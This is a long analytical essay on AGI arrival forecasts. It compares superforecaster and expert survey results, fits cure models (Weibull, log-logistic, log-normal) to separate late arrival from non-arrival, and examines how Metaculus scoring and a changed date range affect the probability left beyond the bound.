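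Much of the drop probably comes from the definition. A system could convince Bostrom that AGI exists even if it cost more to run than the people it might replace, or couldn't do physical work such as roof repair. Neither system would meet the survey's definition, which required cheap AI that could replace human labour completely. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay-contest entry about a similar definition, calls AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less "a much higher bar" than AGI that is superhuman but expensive, or cheap but uneven.

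A later study by the institute fits this explanation. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes bringing together 22 people with opposing views on the danger from AI. Both sides forecast "powerful AI", meaning systems that exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. The sceptics gave it a 90% chance by 2100 and the concerned group gave it 88%. The definition is demanding, but it covers only cognitive work and sets no price. The comparison with the survey is imperfect because these were different people and their deadline was thirty years later than the survey's 2070.

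The definition has to explain a large gap, though. An AI expert who held the median view on both questions would give a 46% chance of an affirmation by 2050 and a 20% chance of AGI by 2070. At least 26 of those 46 points must go to futures in which Bostrom has declared that AGI exists but, twenty years later, AI still can't replace human labour cheaply or cause a comparable transformation. A person could believe this, perhaps because robots are expensive or laws protect jobs, but it is an odd belief for the typical AI expert, particularly as the survey also accepted any transformation of similar depth. For a superforecaster with the median views, the corresponding figure is at least 7.5 of 20.5 points, which is easier to accept.

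The change of setting might also matter, because the survey gave people little reason to reconsider their first impressions. The growth question allows a rough check, since the organisers asked it in both settings with the same threshold and final year. The tournament figures below cover only forecasters who later answered the survey, while the survey figures cover everyone who answered its version of the question.

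| Group | Tournament median (people) | Survey median (people) |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.75% (34) | 3% (78) |
| All experts | 16.9% (10) | 10% (58) |
| Domain experts (AI) | 25% (5) | 5% (23) |

The superforecasters' median hardly changed, even though the money and teamwork were gone and more than twice as many people answered. This suggests that the definition, rather than the setting, lowered their AGI forecast. The evidence isn't conclusive, since effort may make little difference on a question that almost everyone answers with a very low number. Timing doesn't help explain the fall either, because ChatGPT came out during the survey period and, if it affected the answers at all, should have made AGI seem closer.

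For the AI experts, the more likely explanation is that different people answered. Only five of them had forecast the Bostrom question, while 23 took the survey. All five could have kept their forecasts high, and the survey's median would still have been 20% if twelve of the other eighteen gave 20% or less. According to Hadshar, the spread of AI experts' forecasts on the Bostrom question also more than tripled during the tournament, while the superforecasters' spread shrank by about 42%.

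A change of respondents is a weaker explanation for the drop among superforecasters. Those who answered both the survey and the Bostrom question had tournament medians of 21% for 2050 and 74.9% for 2100, almost identical to the full group's, so they were not unusually sceptical. But at most 31 of the survey's 78 superforecasters had answered the Bostrom question. For the other 47 to explain the whole drop, about 39 of them would have had to give 13% or less, making them far more sceptical than their colleagues. Hadshar reports medians for each question, and a proper test would need each person's answers to both.

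### Reading a remainder after this

The superforecasters left a probability of about 11% that the four tests would not be passed by 2100. The equivalent figures were 25% for the Bostrom question and 97% for economic growth. A superforecaster could expect a machine to pass all four tests by 2060 and also expect that world GDP will never grow by 15% in a year, because factories and power stations take time to build. The 97% therefore shouldn't be read as a belief that AI will stay weak. Most of it may well be the probability that such growth never happens.

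Because of these gaps, a researcher also can't work out the chance of AGI arriving after 2100 by asking the same people now whether it will ever arrive and subtracting their old forecast for 2100. The tournament did not ask the first question, so the new survey would need its own definition of AGI. Suppose it used cheap AI that can replace all human labour, and the superforecasters' median chance of its ever arriving was 70%. Subtracting the 74.8% they gave to an affirmation by 2100 would put the chance of late arrival at minus 4.8%. A looser definition might give a believable 10%. That figure would be just as meaningless, but the error would be easier to miss. To divide the remaining probability between late arrival and no arrival, the researcher has to ask the same people about both time frames, in the same words and at the same time.

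## Why three answers cannot separate late arrival from never

In January 2024, TIME published a chart comparing several AGI forecasts, including the superforecasters' answers about Bostrom. For each of 31 superforecasters, the chart's makers fitted a probability distribution to three answers, for 2030, 2050 and 2100. *When Might AI Outsmart Us?* (Henshall, 2024), the article that ran with the chart, gives 2070 as the superforecasters' date for AGI.

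Henshall does not name the type of curve or say whether every curve had to reach 100% eventually. If they all did, the fitting treated each superforecaster as certain that AGI would come someday, whatever that person believed. The date of 2070 doesn't show whether they did, because curves that imply very different probabilities of AGI never arriving can reach 50% at almost the same time.

### Splitting a forecast into whether and when

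Any forecast of this kind can be written as a product:

F(t) = p × G(t)

Here p is the probability that AGI ever arrives, and G(t) is the probability that it has arrived by date t if it ever does. G starts at 0 and eventually reaches 100%, while F levels off at p. With the horizon H at the end of 2100,

late arrival = p × (1 − G(H))

never = 1 − p

We can't recover both factors from the forecast for 2100, since 0.80 × 0.935 and 1 × 0.748 both give 74.8%. The answers for 2030 and 2050 help if we already know the shape of G, because then only one value of p may fit. But the forecasters gave only three probabilities, so whoever draws the curve has to choose its shape.

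### Three curves through the same medians

The fits below are an original calculation from the medians that Hadshar reports for the superforecasters, and not a result of the tournament. The medians are 1%, 20.5% and 74.8%, at 8, 28 and 78 years after 2022, and "arrival" means that Bostrom affirms AGI. Each of the three shapes is a standard choice for the time until something happens:

Weibull: G(t) = 1 − exp(−(t/λ)^k)

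log-logistic: G(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β))

log-normal: G(t) = Φ((ln t − μ)/σ)

In the last formula, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Each shape has two parameters, and p is a third, so there are three unknowns for three answers.

For the Weibull, the solution is p = 0.759, k = 2.53 and λ = 44.2 years. At 2100, (78/44.2)^2.53 is about 4.2, so G = 1 − exp(−4.2) ≈ 0.985, and 0.759 × 0.985 gives 74.8%, matching the answer for that year. The log-logistic also passes through all three answers, with p = 0.933, β = 2.60 and α = 45.6 years.

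The log-normal can't quite match all three answers with p at or below 100%. If it matches the 2050 and 2100 answers exactly, it comes closest to the 2030 answer at p = 100% (μ = 3.90, σ = 0.69), where it gives 0.4% instead of 1%.

| | Weibull | Log-logistic | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| By 2040 | 7.4% | 7.6% | 7.1% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| By 2075 | 60% | 56% | 54% |
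| By 2100 | 74.8% | 74.8% | 74.8% |
| By 2150 | 75.9% | 87.3% | 91.8% |
| By 2200 | 75.9% | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| At any date (p) | 75.9% | 93.3% | 100% |
| Late arrival | 1.1% | 18.5% | 25.2% |
| Never | 24.1% | 6.7% | 0% |

All three curves reach 50% between 2067 and 2072, so TIME's 2070 would fit any of them. The curves stay close until 2100 but imply very different chances of an affirmation after that. If 2100 ended without one, the Weibull forecaster would see about a 5% chance that it ever comes, the log-logistic forecaster would see a 73% chance, and the log-normal forecaster would still be certain that it will come.

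The difference comes from the tails. A Weibull curve this steep implies that AGI, if it ever comes, will almost certainly come by 2100. The curve can therefore fit a probability as low as 74.8% by that year only if the rest is assigned to "never". A log-normal curve has a long tail and can place the same 25.2 points in later centuries. Nothing the superforecasters wrote favours one tail over the other.

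The log-normal's failure to match the 2030 answer is at most weak evidence against it. The miss is only 0.6 of a percentage point, and a forecaster who writes 1% for a remote possibility has probably not thought hard about whether 0.5% would be better. The same imprecision makes the curves that do fit unreliable, because moving the 2030 answer half a point either way shifts "never" across most of its possible range. If the 2030 median had been 0.5%, the log-logistic would put "never" at about 16 points instead of 7, and if it had been 1.5%, the best log-logistic would put "never" at zero.

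The probability of "never" also depends on the starting date. Counting from 2022 is natural for a forecast made that year, but AI researchers usually date their field from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College. Counted from 1956, the same three answers fall at 74, 94 and 144 years, and a log-normal curve passes through all of them with p at about 0.757. This leaves 24 points for "never", whereas the same family of curve gave zero when counted from 2022.

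### Continuing the last fifty years

A simpler approach is to extend the last part of the forecast instead of fitting a curve to all three answers. The probability of no affirmation falls from 79.5% in 2050 to 25.2% in 2100, which is 31.7% of its earlier size. This is equivalent to a chance of about 2.3% each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already. If that rate continued, the 25.2% would fall to 8.0% by 2150 and 2.5% by 2200.

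This is a reasonable picture of how Mara's kind of belief might look, but it assumes that AGI eventually arrives, because an annual chance that never falls makes arrival certain in the end. If half of the 25.2 points were "never" and the same annual chance applied only to the other half, 16.6% would remain in 2150 and 13.9% in 2200.

There is also reason to expect the rate to fall. If AGI had still not arrived after two centuries, a forecaster would start to suspect a permanent obstacle and would give a lower chance for the following year than a forecaster in 2050 did. How much lower depends on how likely they originally thought such an obstacle was, which the forecast for 2100 does not include.

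### The same problem in medicine

Medical researchers face a similar question when a trial ends. Of the patients who haven't relapsed, a few will relapse later and the others never will, but on the last day of the trial they look the same. Statisticians use "cure models" to estimate how many belong to each group.

*Mixture cure model methodology in survival analysis* (Maller, Resnick and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to a 1949 paper by Boag, who studied the survival of 121 women with breast cancer. Boag assumed that treatment had permanently cured some of them and that survival times among the rest followed a log-normal curve. The equation is the one above. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction* (Yuen and Musta, 2024) writes it as F(t) = pF_u(t), where p is the share of patients who are not cured and F_u describes when those patients relapse.

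Other fields use the same model. Economists use it to study how long unemployed people take to find work, since some never will, and engineers use it to study how long machines run before failing, since some may never fail (Amico and Van Keilegom, 2017, *Cure models in survival analysis*).

In medicine, p is a share of many patients, while for AGI it is one person's degree of belief about a single event. The equation is the same in both cases, but there is less evidence for AGI. According to Maller and colleagues, an exponential curve fitted the 121 breast cancer patients slightly better than the log-normal, but Boag kept the log-normal because it also described other cancers well. AGI forecasters have no comparable data to help them choose a curve.

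### When the data can identify a cure

Statisticians call p identifiable if only one value of p is compatible with what they could observe. They use the word in two senses, and relying on the wrong one can easily give false reassurance.

The weaker sense requires that no two combinations of p and G in the formula produce the same F at every date, including dates after the study. Li, Taylor and Sy (2001), in *Identifiability of cure models*, showed that the standard model meets this requirement except when all uncured patients have the same pattern of timing and the chance of cure can vary in any way with some characteristic of the patient. Hanin and Huang (2014), in *Identifiability of cure models revisited*, proved results for a wider range of models and corrected errors in earlier work.

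Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness* that Weibull, log-logistic, gamma and log-normal cure models are all identifiable in this sense. That is why the Weibull and log-logistic calculations in the table each produced a definite p. But the result applies only within one family of curves, so it does not help us choose between families, and that choice caused most of the difference in the table.

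The stronger sense concerns estimates from real data and requires long enough follow-up. In its strict form, the study must continue at least until the latest time an uncured patient could relapse. Otherwise, as Mudunkotuwa and colleagues explain, a patient who is still well at the end could be cured or about to relapse, and the data do not determine what share of these patients are cured.

Their worked example illustrates sufficient follow-up. In it, researchers followed 261 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia for up to 7.3 years. The event was death, relapse or failure to reach remission. The last event occurred after 4.6 years, and the survival curve then stayed flat at 32.7%. A Weibull cure model estimated that 32.2% of patients were cured and that only 0.2% of the others were still free of the event at the end.

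Log-logistic and gamma cure models fitted those patients' data almost as well as the Weibull. The choice of model matters less here than it does for AGI, because any curve that fits has to flatten near the level the patients have already reached. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues then cut the same data off after one year. The curve was still falling at that point, with no visible plateau, so they would not use a cure model on the shortened data.

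The usual mistake with short follow-up is to count people as cured when the event just hasn't happened to them yet. Silva-Resende, Alvares and colleagues (2026) warn in *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* that this often inflates the estimated cure share. Reading all of a forecaster's remaining probability as "never" would be the extreme case of this mistake, because it leaves no probability for late arrival.

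However, fitted models can err in either direction. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe a study of six cancer trials in which early cure models gave misleading estimates of average survival, and nobody could have predicted whether the estimates would prove too high or too low.

Even a flat stretch can mislead, since a disease with very late relapses may go years without one. In a study that Maller and colleagues cite, the time doctors need to wait ranged from 2.6 years for pancreatic cancer to 25.2 years for salivary gland cancer, and for breast and thyroid cancer it was longer than the available records. *Treatment of Follicular Lymphoma With CHOP and Anti-CD20 Therapy* reports a trial with 15 years of follow-up, which was long enough for researchers to estimate a cure share using a log-normal model. They still repeated the analysis with different cut-off dates to see whether the estimate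 changed.

### Why a forecast to 2100 is too short

A forecast that stops at 2100 is like a trial that ends that year. The superforecasters' probability rises by 54.3 percentage points in the last fifty years of the forecast, so it shows no sign of a plateau. The forecast is more like the leukaemia data after one year than after seven.

The strict requirement may seem unreasonable, because no one can name a date after which AGI's arrival would be impossible. Yuen and Musta raise the same objection for cancer, where a relapse after 20 years is very rare but does happen. They propose calling follow-up sufficient in practice when less than, say, 1% of eventual relapses are still to come.

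None of the three fitted curves passes even this test. The Weibull fails narrowly, with 1.5% of the probability in G falling after 2100. The figure is 20% under the log-logistic and 25% under the log-normal.

Another rule that Mudunkotuwa and colleagues describe divides the share of uncured patients still waiting at the end by the share of all patients still waiting at that point. A cure model is acceptable under this rule only if the ratio is below 0.05 and the cured share is above 2.5%. The ratio was 0.006 in the leukaemia trial. For the superforecasters, it is 0.060 with the Weibull fit and 0.79 with the log-logistic, while the log-normal fit has no "never" share.

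Even a pass would not have proved much, because each score uses the fitted curve to estimate how much is still to come. A curve with a thin tail will therefore always make the follow-up look better than a curve with a thick one. In a trial with hundreds of patients, researchers can compare how well different curves fit. With three answers and three unknowns, there is no data left to check a curve that passes through every point.

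Silva-Resende and colleagues calculate how much longer a study would have to run. For a forecasting question, the same approach gives the cut-off date after which only 1% of eventual arrivals would come. That date is about 2103 under the Weibull distribution, 2266 under the log-normal and 2289 under the log-logistic. An organiser would therefore need to know the shape of the tail before choosing a safe cut-off date.

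Statisticians have developed corrections for studies that end too early. Maller and colleagues describe one that compares successive stretches of the curve, each longer than the last by the same factor, and uses the slowdown between them to estimate how much is still to come. It still requires assuming a particular kind of thick tail, but that is a weaker assumption than a full formula.

The correction fails on the superforecasters' medians. The probability rises by 54.3 points between 28 and 78 years, but by only about 19 over the matching earlier stretch, from about 10 to 28 years, if we take roughly 1.8% as the probability after 10 years. The correction relies on the later stretch adding less than the earlier one, so it can't work on a forecast that ends while most of the probability is still arriving. Here the later stretch adds nearly three times as much, and the formula gives about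 minus 8% as the probability that AGI ever arrives.

In medicine, it is not unusual for several curves to fit the same trial equally well. *Blended Survival Curves* describes a leukaemia trial with about four years of follow-up, in which researchers observed no death for more than 70% of the 810 patients. Five standard curves, including all three in the table above, fitted those years reasonably well, and researchers then extended them to 15 years. Doctors can keep following the patients to learn which extension was right. The organisers of a forecast wouldn't have to wait, because they could ask about later dates, or whether AGI will ever arrive, on the same day as the original questions.

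### What holds without a curve

One conclusion survives every choice of curve. "Never" is part of the remainder, so for the superforecasters' medians

0% ≤ never ≤ 25.2%

and p lies somewhere between 74.8% and 100%.

More detail about the years before 2100 cannot narrow this range unless we also assume something about the shape of the curve. Even if a forecast gave a probability for every day up to 2100, any p from 74.8% to 100% would fit it. Dividing the forecast by p gives G up to 2100, and G can then rise to 100% in later centuries. (At p = 74.8%, G has already reached 100% by 2100.) Multiplying G by p recovers the original forecast exactly. The same argument applies to a Metaculus forecast, since the platform collects only a single total for everything beyond its range.

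Additional forecasts can narrow the range of possible probabilities for "never". If a forecaster gives a 3% chance that some disaster permanently ends civilisation before AGI exists, "never" must be at least 3%. If a forecaster gives an 85% chance of arrival by 2200, "never" can be at most 15%. Fitting a curve to the first three answers cannot supply either forecast.

The AI experts' range is narrower, at 0% to 13%, but that doesn't show they have less doubt about AGI ever arriving. The superforecasters could put the chance that it never arrives at 2% and the experts at 10%, since both figures are within their groups' ranges.

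### A group's medians are not one person's curve

The calculation above treats the three medians as one superforecaster's answers, but the middle answer for each date may come from a different person.

A group's median can hide a large probability of "never". Suppose 17 of 31 forecasters are certain AGI will come eventually, and the other 14 give it only a 40% chance of ever coming. The group's median probability of eventual arrival is 100%, so its median for "never" is zero. Yet nearly half the group thinks AGI will probably never arrive, and the average probability of "never" is 27%. A curve through the group's medians could level off at 100% without reflecting those 14 forecasters' doubts.

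TIME's method was better in this respect because it started from individual answers, but each superforecaster gave only three. Fitting 31 curves means making the same assumption about the tail 31 times, so averaging them won't cancel any error in that assumption.

### What AI Impacts found about the choice of curve

The best evidence on how much the choice of curve matters in practice is *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024). Adamczewski wrote it for AI Impacts, the project that ran the survey of AI researchers reported by Grace and colleagues, and reanalysed the survey's 2023 answers. Each respondent had given three pairs of a year and a probability. Earlier analyses had fitted a gamma distribution, another standard curve for waiting times, to each respondent's three pairs.

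A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually can't pass through three points. Adamczewski found that the typical fit was acceptable but more than 15% were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance of the event within 150 years, which left 10% for a later date or never, but the curve fitted to that respondent's answers left only 0.02%.

Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, and also tried the Weibull and a more general form of the gamma. These changes altered the results for individuals but barely moved the combined forecast.

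Adamczewski's curves are ordinary probability distributions over dates, which all reach 100% eventually, so p is 1 in every case. The comparison shows that the choice of curve makes little difference once we assume eventual arrival. It can't show how much the results would change if respondents were allowed to doubt that the event would ever happen, so it doesn't contradict the table above, where the type of curve changed "never" from 24 points to none.

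Some respondents may have had such doubts. Those given fixed probabilities had to name the number of years until machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. For a 90% chance, the median answer was 100 years, but the mean was about a million. A few huge answers must have pulled the mean that high. Like the very distant dates in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, they probably stand for "never", but on a curve that has to reach 100%, they count as extremely late arrivals.

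The respondents who received fixed years could not indicate whether they expected AGI to arrive late or never. On the occupations question they gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and their median for 50 years was 10%. For a typical person in this group, the fitted curve therefore had to place 90% of the probability after the last date in the questionnaire, with no data on how to distribute it.

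Changing how people's forecasts were combined made a much larger difference than changing the curves. Earlier analyses averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski preferred the median, with very low confidence that this was an improvement. On the occupations question, the probabilities for 2080 and 2100 formed a large cluster near 0% and another near 100%. The average falls between the clusters, where almost nobody's answer lies, and the median can jump from one cluster to the other when a few people change their minds.

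With gamma curves and averaging, the combined forecast for automating every occupation reaches 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. The later date may partly reflect doubt that full automation will ever happen, not just an expectation of very slow progress. It is more than seven centuries after the last year that half the respondents considered, and the method had no way to record "never", so fitting the curves would have turned any such doubt into a later date.

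Similar caution applies to Henshall's remark that 18% of the surveyed experts think AGI won't be reached until after 2100. For the question about machines doing every task, the fixed-years group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead, the last of which falls in 2063. Any claim about their views on 2100 has to come from a fitted curve, and the wording "until after 2100" treats any doubt they had that AGI will ever arrive as a belief that it will arrive late.

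## Metaculus date questions with an open upper bound

Forecasters on Metaculus draw their own probability curves, so nobody has to guess the shape from three answers. One of the platform's AGI questions, number 5121, used to cover dates up to the end of 2199, much later than the 2022 tournament did. As of February 2025, 1,499 people had forecast on it, and their combined forecast had a median of 4 April 2030. It left 1.7% for anything after 25 December 2199, about a fifteenth of what the superforecasters left for anything after 2100.

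Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) requires a single AI system to pass a hard Turing test that allows images and audio, and to assemble a scale model of a Ferrari or something equivalent. The system must also average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, with no subject below 75%, and solve at least 90% of the APPS programming problems at the first attempt. The model car makes this a test of robotics as well as intellect, so software that outperformed every office worker would still fail if it couldn't control a robot well enough to build the kit.

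### From sliders to a community forecast

Users move sliders to shape a logistic distribution, which looks like the normal bell curve but has thicker tails. They can combine up to five of these distributions and choose the weight of each. A table under the graph lists the user's median, the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the total probability past any open bound.

That total is all a user can record about what happens after the range ends. When Metaculus first introduced open bounds, users could not set the total directly. It was the part of their curve that extended past the upper bound. A user who wants to leave 10% there can now add a second curve, push it all the way to the right and give it a tenth of the weight. The user has to do this deliberately, and the steps are the same whether they expect AGI in 2250 or never.

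Metaculus stores a forecast on a date question as 201 cumulative probabilities. If the question has an open upper bound, the last of these can't exceed 99.9%, so even a user who is certain of AGI by 2199 must leave 0.1% for later. Instructions that Metaculus (2023) gave to programmers capped a setting called "high" at 99.01%, which suggests that the minimum was then about 1%.

Metaculus combines the forecasts into what it describes as a median weighted by recency. It ranks each person's latest forecast from oldest to newest and gives the nth a weight proportional to e^√n. With 1,900 forecasters, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight, so a few dozen people who visit the page after a big announcement can shift the community's date noticeably.

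Old forecasts also expire, though slowly on a question like this one. By default, Metaculus withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's life has passed without the user confirming it. That takes about five weeks on a question open for a year, but almost 18 years on one open from August 2020 to December 2199.

### How the score works

Metaculus bases its scores on the natural logarithm. Suppose a system passes all four tests on a date inside the range. What counts then is the forecaster's density at that date, meaning how much probability they concentrated around it:

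score = ln(density at the date)

The scale is set so that a forecast spread evenly over the range has a density of 1 everywhere, which scores zero. The 201 stored values divide the range into 200 equal steps. A forecaster who puts 3% in the step where the date falls has a density of 0.03 × 200 = 6 there and scores ln 6, or about 1.79. One who puts 0.25% there has a density of 0.5 and scores −0.69. Metaculus adds a small uniform density to every forecast to keep the density from falling below 0.01, so the worst possible score inside the range is −4.61.

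If no system passes by the end of the range, there is no density to score, so the total past the bound counts like a yes/no forecast:

score = ln(total probability after the bound)

Two more invented forecasters, Nadia and Erik, draw identical curves up to the end of 2199 and each leave 10% beyond it. Nadia's 10% is for AGI arriving in 2250, and Erik's is for AGI never arriving. If AGI arrives in 2032, they get the same score because their curves have the same density there. If 2199 ends without AGI, both score ln 0.10, or −2.30. If AGI then arrives in 2250, Nadia will have been right and Erik wrong, but their scores will stay the same because Metaculus will have resolved the question half a century earlier.

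The scoring rule rewards Nadia and Erik for stating the total honestly. A forecaster who believes there is a 10% chance of no arrival by 2199 gets the best average score by leaving 10% above the upper bound, and a worse one by leaving 5% or 20%. This holds whether the 10% is all late arrival, all never, or a mixture. Metaculus then converts the logarithms into points that compare a forecast with an even spread or with other people's forecasts, and Nadia and Erik get the same points on either comparison.

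### If nothing happens by the closing date

Question 5121 was originally set to close on 24 December 2199, one day before the end of its range. If no system had passed by then, the question would resolve as later than the upper bound, as the SpaceX booster question did. It would resolve this way whether AGI arrived in 2201 or never.

Metaculus could also declare the question ambiguous or annul it if nobody could tell whether a system had passed, or if one of the tests no longer existed and had no reasonable substitute. Forecasts would then go unscored, as they would if humanity had died out, though in that case there would be no formal ruling.

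Forecasters who care about their scores have a reason to leave extinction out of "never", because no one would be around to score them. Suppose a forecaster sees a 90% chance of AGI by 2199, a 6% chance of a later arrival and a 4% chance that humanity goes extinct first. Her honest probability that AGI won't arrive by 2199 is 10%. But she can only be scored in the 96% of futures where extinction doesn't come first, so the probability that gives her the best average score is 6/96, or 6.25%.

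Few users are likely to be making that calculation, since the points are so far in the future. A reader commenting under *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* worked out the odds that points awarded in 2100 would matter to a present-day forecaster. The reader gave a 6% chance that Metaculus would survive until then, a 1% chance that the forecaster would be alive, and a 15% chance that the forecaster would still care if both survived. Together, these come to about one in 10,000, and the odds would be far worse for points awarded in 2199. The probability that users leave past the bound is therefore more like a survey answer given without reward than a bet.

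Even a correct prediction of an early date would score few points under the original closing date. Metaculus averages scores over every moment from the opening to the scheduled close, and if a question resolves early, the unused time counts as zero. This rule stops forecasters from gaining by exaggerating the chance of an event early on, when the question could only resolve "yes", and lowering it near the end. But if the arrival came in April 2033, 12.6 years into the question's 179-year life, a forecaster whose prediction was worth 100 points throughout would receive only seven.

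### The range now ends in 2079

Copies of the page for question 5121 show its range ending in 2199 until October 2025 and in 2079 by February 2026. Metaculus says changing an open question is "highly discouraged" because people may have relied on the details when they forecast. It also says it typically notes any changes on the question's page.

A shorter range has some advantages. If the question closed at the end of 2079, an arrival in April 2033 would come 21% of the way through the question's life instead of 7%, so the same forecaster would receive 21 points. Forecasts that weren't updated would expire after about six years instead of eighteen. Someone who is 25 today would be 78 when the question closed and would have a fair chance of seeing the result.

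But the probability past the bound now covers more outcomes. AGI arriving in 2085 used to fall inside the range, with its own probability density, and is now grouped with AGI arriving in 2250 or never.

Mara and Tom, the invented forecasters who agree up to 2100, would be impossible to tell apart on the new range. On the old range, Mara, who is certain of AGI by 2200, would have left the minimum of 0.1% above the upper bound, and Tom, who thinks it will come by 2100 or not at all, would have left 25%. On the new range, each leaves about 38% if their probability that AGI has arrived rises evenly from 50% in 2060 to 75% in 2100.

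In February 2025, the community forecast gave a 25% probability that AGI would not arrive by April 2038 and a 1.7% probability that it would not arrive by the end of 2199. If the question's upper bound had then moved from 2199 to the end of 2079 and nobody had changed their mind, the probability beyond the bound would have risen from 1.7% to somewhere below 25%. A constant annual chance of arrival from 2038 to 2199 would put it at 12.5%. A falling annual chance is more plausible, since a long failure would point to a permanent obstacle. In one simple version that fits both forecast probabilities, the remaining probability roughly halves each time the number of years since February 2025 doubles, which leaves about 6% at the end of 2079. More than two thirds of that 6% would be for AGI arriving between 2080 and 2199.

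Between February 2025 and October 2026, the community's median moved a few months later, but its upper quartile moved earlier, from April 2038 to October 2036. Applying the same halving pattern to the published quartiles gives an estimate of about 4% after 2079, while a constant annual chance would again give about 12%. A reader who saw 1.7% in 2025 and about 4% in 2026 might conclude that doubts about AGI had more than doubled, when the only cause was the new range.

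Metaculus could convert a curve from the old range to the new one exactly, because the old curve shows how much probability the forecaster placed after 2079. It can't convert a curve drawn on the new range back to the old one, because the forecaster never specified how much of the probability after 2079 fell before 2200.

### Where the two questions stand

Metaculus has a second, easier AGI question, number 3479, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which opened seven months before question 5121. It also requires a single system to pass four tests, but none of them needs a robot. The tests are a less demanding Turing test, a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam), and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The question's date range still ran to 2200 in early 2026.

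The table gives the community's median for each question, followed in brackets by the dates between which the middle half of the probability fell.

| Date | General AI (5121) | Weakly general AI (3479) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 (October 2026 to April 2038) | |
| July 2025 | | 2 May 2027 (December 2025 to May 2030) |
| 30 October 2025 | June 2033 (October 2028 to June 2045) | 17 October 2027 |
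| 20 June 2026 | February 2033 (March 2029 to June 2041) | 23 June 2028 (November 2026 to March 2032) |
| 26 October 2026 | 8 November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | 3 September 2027 (September 2026 to November 2029) |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 | |

Neither question had resolved by the last date in its column. In early December 2026, question 5121 was still open on Metaculus, with a median forecast of 15 April 2030. That is within two weeks of the February 2025 median, although the date is now little more than three years away instead of five.

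Question 3479 kept its long range, so it can serve as a rough control for the change to question 5121. Between October 2025 and June 2026, the median for question 3479, which covers the weaker system, moved eight months later. Over the same period, the median for question 5121 moved four months earlier, its upper quartile moved four years earlier, and the middle half of its probability narrowed from almost 17 years to about 12. For question 3479, the middle half widened by about a year between July 2025 and the June 2026 figures from Metaculus.

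Moving the end of the range shouldn't change anyone's opinion about 2041, so this may suggest that the range affects the dates people enter as well as the total probability past the bound. Users place their curves by eye, and a date that looked early on an axis ending in 2199 looks later on one ending in 2079. The evidence is weak because the range changed only once, the change coincided with eight months of AI news, and robotics may have moved differently from the skills in the easier question.

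On 26 October 2026, according to Metaculus, the community gave a 25% chance that the first weakly general system had come by 23 September, even though the question was still open. Some of that 25% probably belongs to people who forecast long ago and never returned. Others may believe that a system had already met the criteria and that Metaculus would eventually recognise it, since a date question resolves to the day the event happened, not the day someone confirmed it. In either case, the forecasts don't fully reflect what everyone can see on the page, even for dates that have already passed, and there is no reason to expect forecasters to take more care over dates in the 22nd century.

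### How much a remainder of 1.7% can tell

The simplest way to read the February 2025 remainder is to leave it unsplit and treat it as an upper limit on the probability that AGI never arrives. The Metaculus community therefore gave "never" at most a 1.7% chance. For the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, the limit was 25.2%, which leaves room for serious doubt about whether AGI will ever arrive. Someone who accepted the Metaculus figure could endow an institution to oversee AGI for two centuries without worrying much that AGI would never arrive.

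A small probability is also consistent with the early median. Most of the obstacles that could permanently prevent AGI, such as a global ban or the collapse of civilisation, would have to occur before AGI arrives. If AGI has an even chance of arriving within about five years, there is little time for that to happen. A forecaster can believe that such events are quite likely over the next two centuries and still assign very little probability to "never".

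It is less clear that the 1.7% measures a considered belief. We can check this on the weaker question, because in July 2025 Metaculus displayed the total probability beyond each end of its range. The community gave 1.5% to dates after 2200 and 0.1% to dates before March 2020. Forecasters knew by then that no such system had appeared before March 2020, so the 0.1% must come from the software's minimum. The upper end has the same minimum, so the current rules don't explain about 1.4 percentage points of the 1.5%. If the older minimum of about 1% still had much influence, the figure for the lower end would probably have been higher too.

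The shape of a typical curve doesn't explain those 1.4 points either. The axis Metaculus used for the weaker question squeezes distant years together, and its last few marks are 2055, 2074, 2096, 2141 and 2200. A single logistic curve drawn on that axis with the community's median and upper quartile would leave less than 0.01% after 2200. Many forecasters must therefore have drawn much wider curves or deliberately placed some probability after 2200.

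It is harder to tell what forecasters meant by the remainders, but their similarity may be a clue. The upper quartile for the harder question was eight years later than for the easier one, yet its remainder was only 0.2 points larger. If the remainders mainly reflected slow progress, the harder question, which also requires the system to build a model car, should have had a noticeably larger one. Catastrophes, permanent bans and questions that nobody properly resolves would affect both about equally. This suggests that forecasters meant "never", or at least no recorded arrival. However, the two figures are five months apart, and the same pattern would appear if forecasters habitually left a percent or two past the bound on any long question.

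The other doubt is about who answers, since anyone can forecast on Metaculus and people choose their own questions. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who founded the platform with the astronomer Greg Laughlin, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other powerful technologies. Metaculus lists AI and effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, among its main subjects. People who think AGI will never arrive have little reason to forecast its date, so they are probably the least likely to take part.

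Comparing the Metaculus forecasts with the tournament's gives some idea of the size of the self-selection effect. On the tournament's own four-test question, a curve through the superforecasters' dates put about 11% of the probability after 2100. For the Metaculus community in February 2025, the halving pattern puts about 4% after 2100, on a harder set of tests. Part of the difference must come from timing, since the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT existed and the Metaculus users answered after more than two years of rapid progress. But self-selection probably explains some of it.

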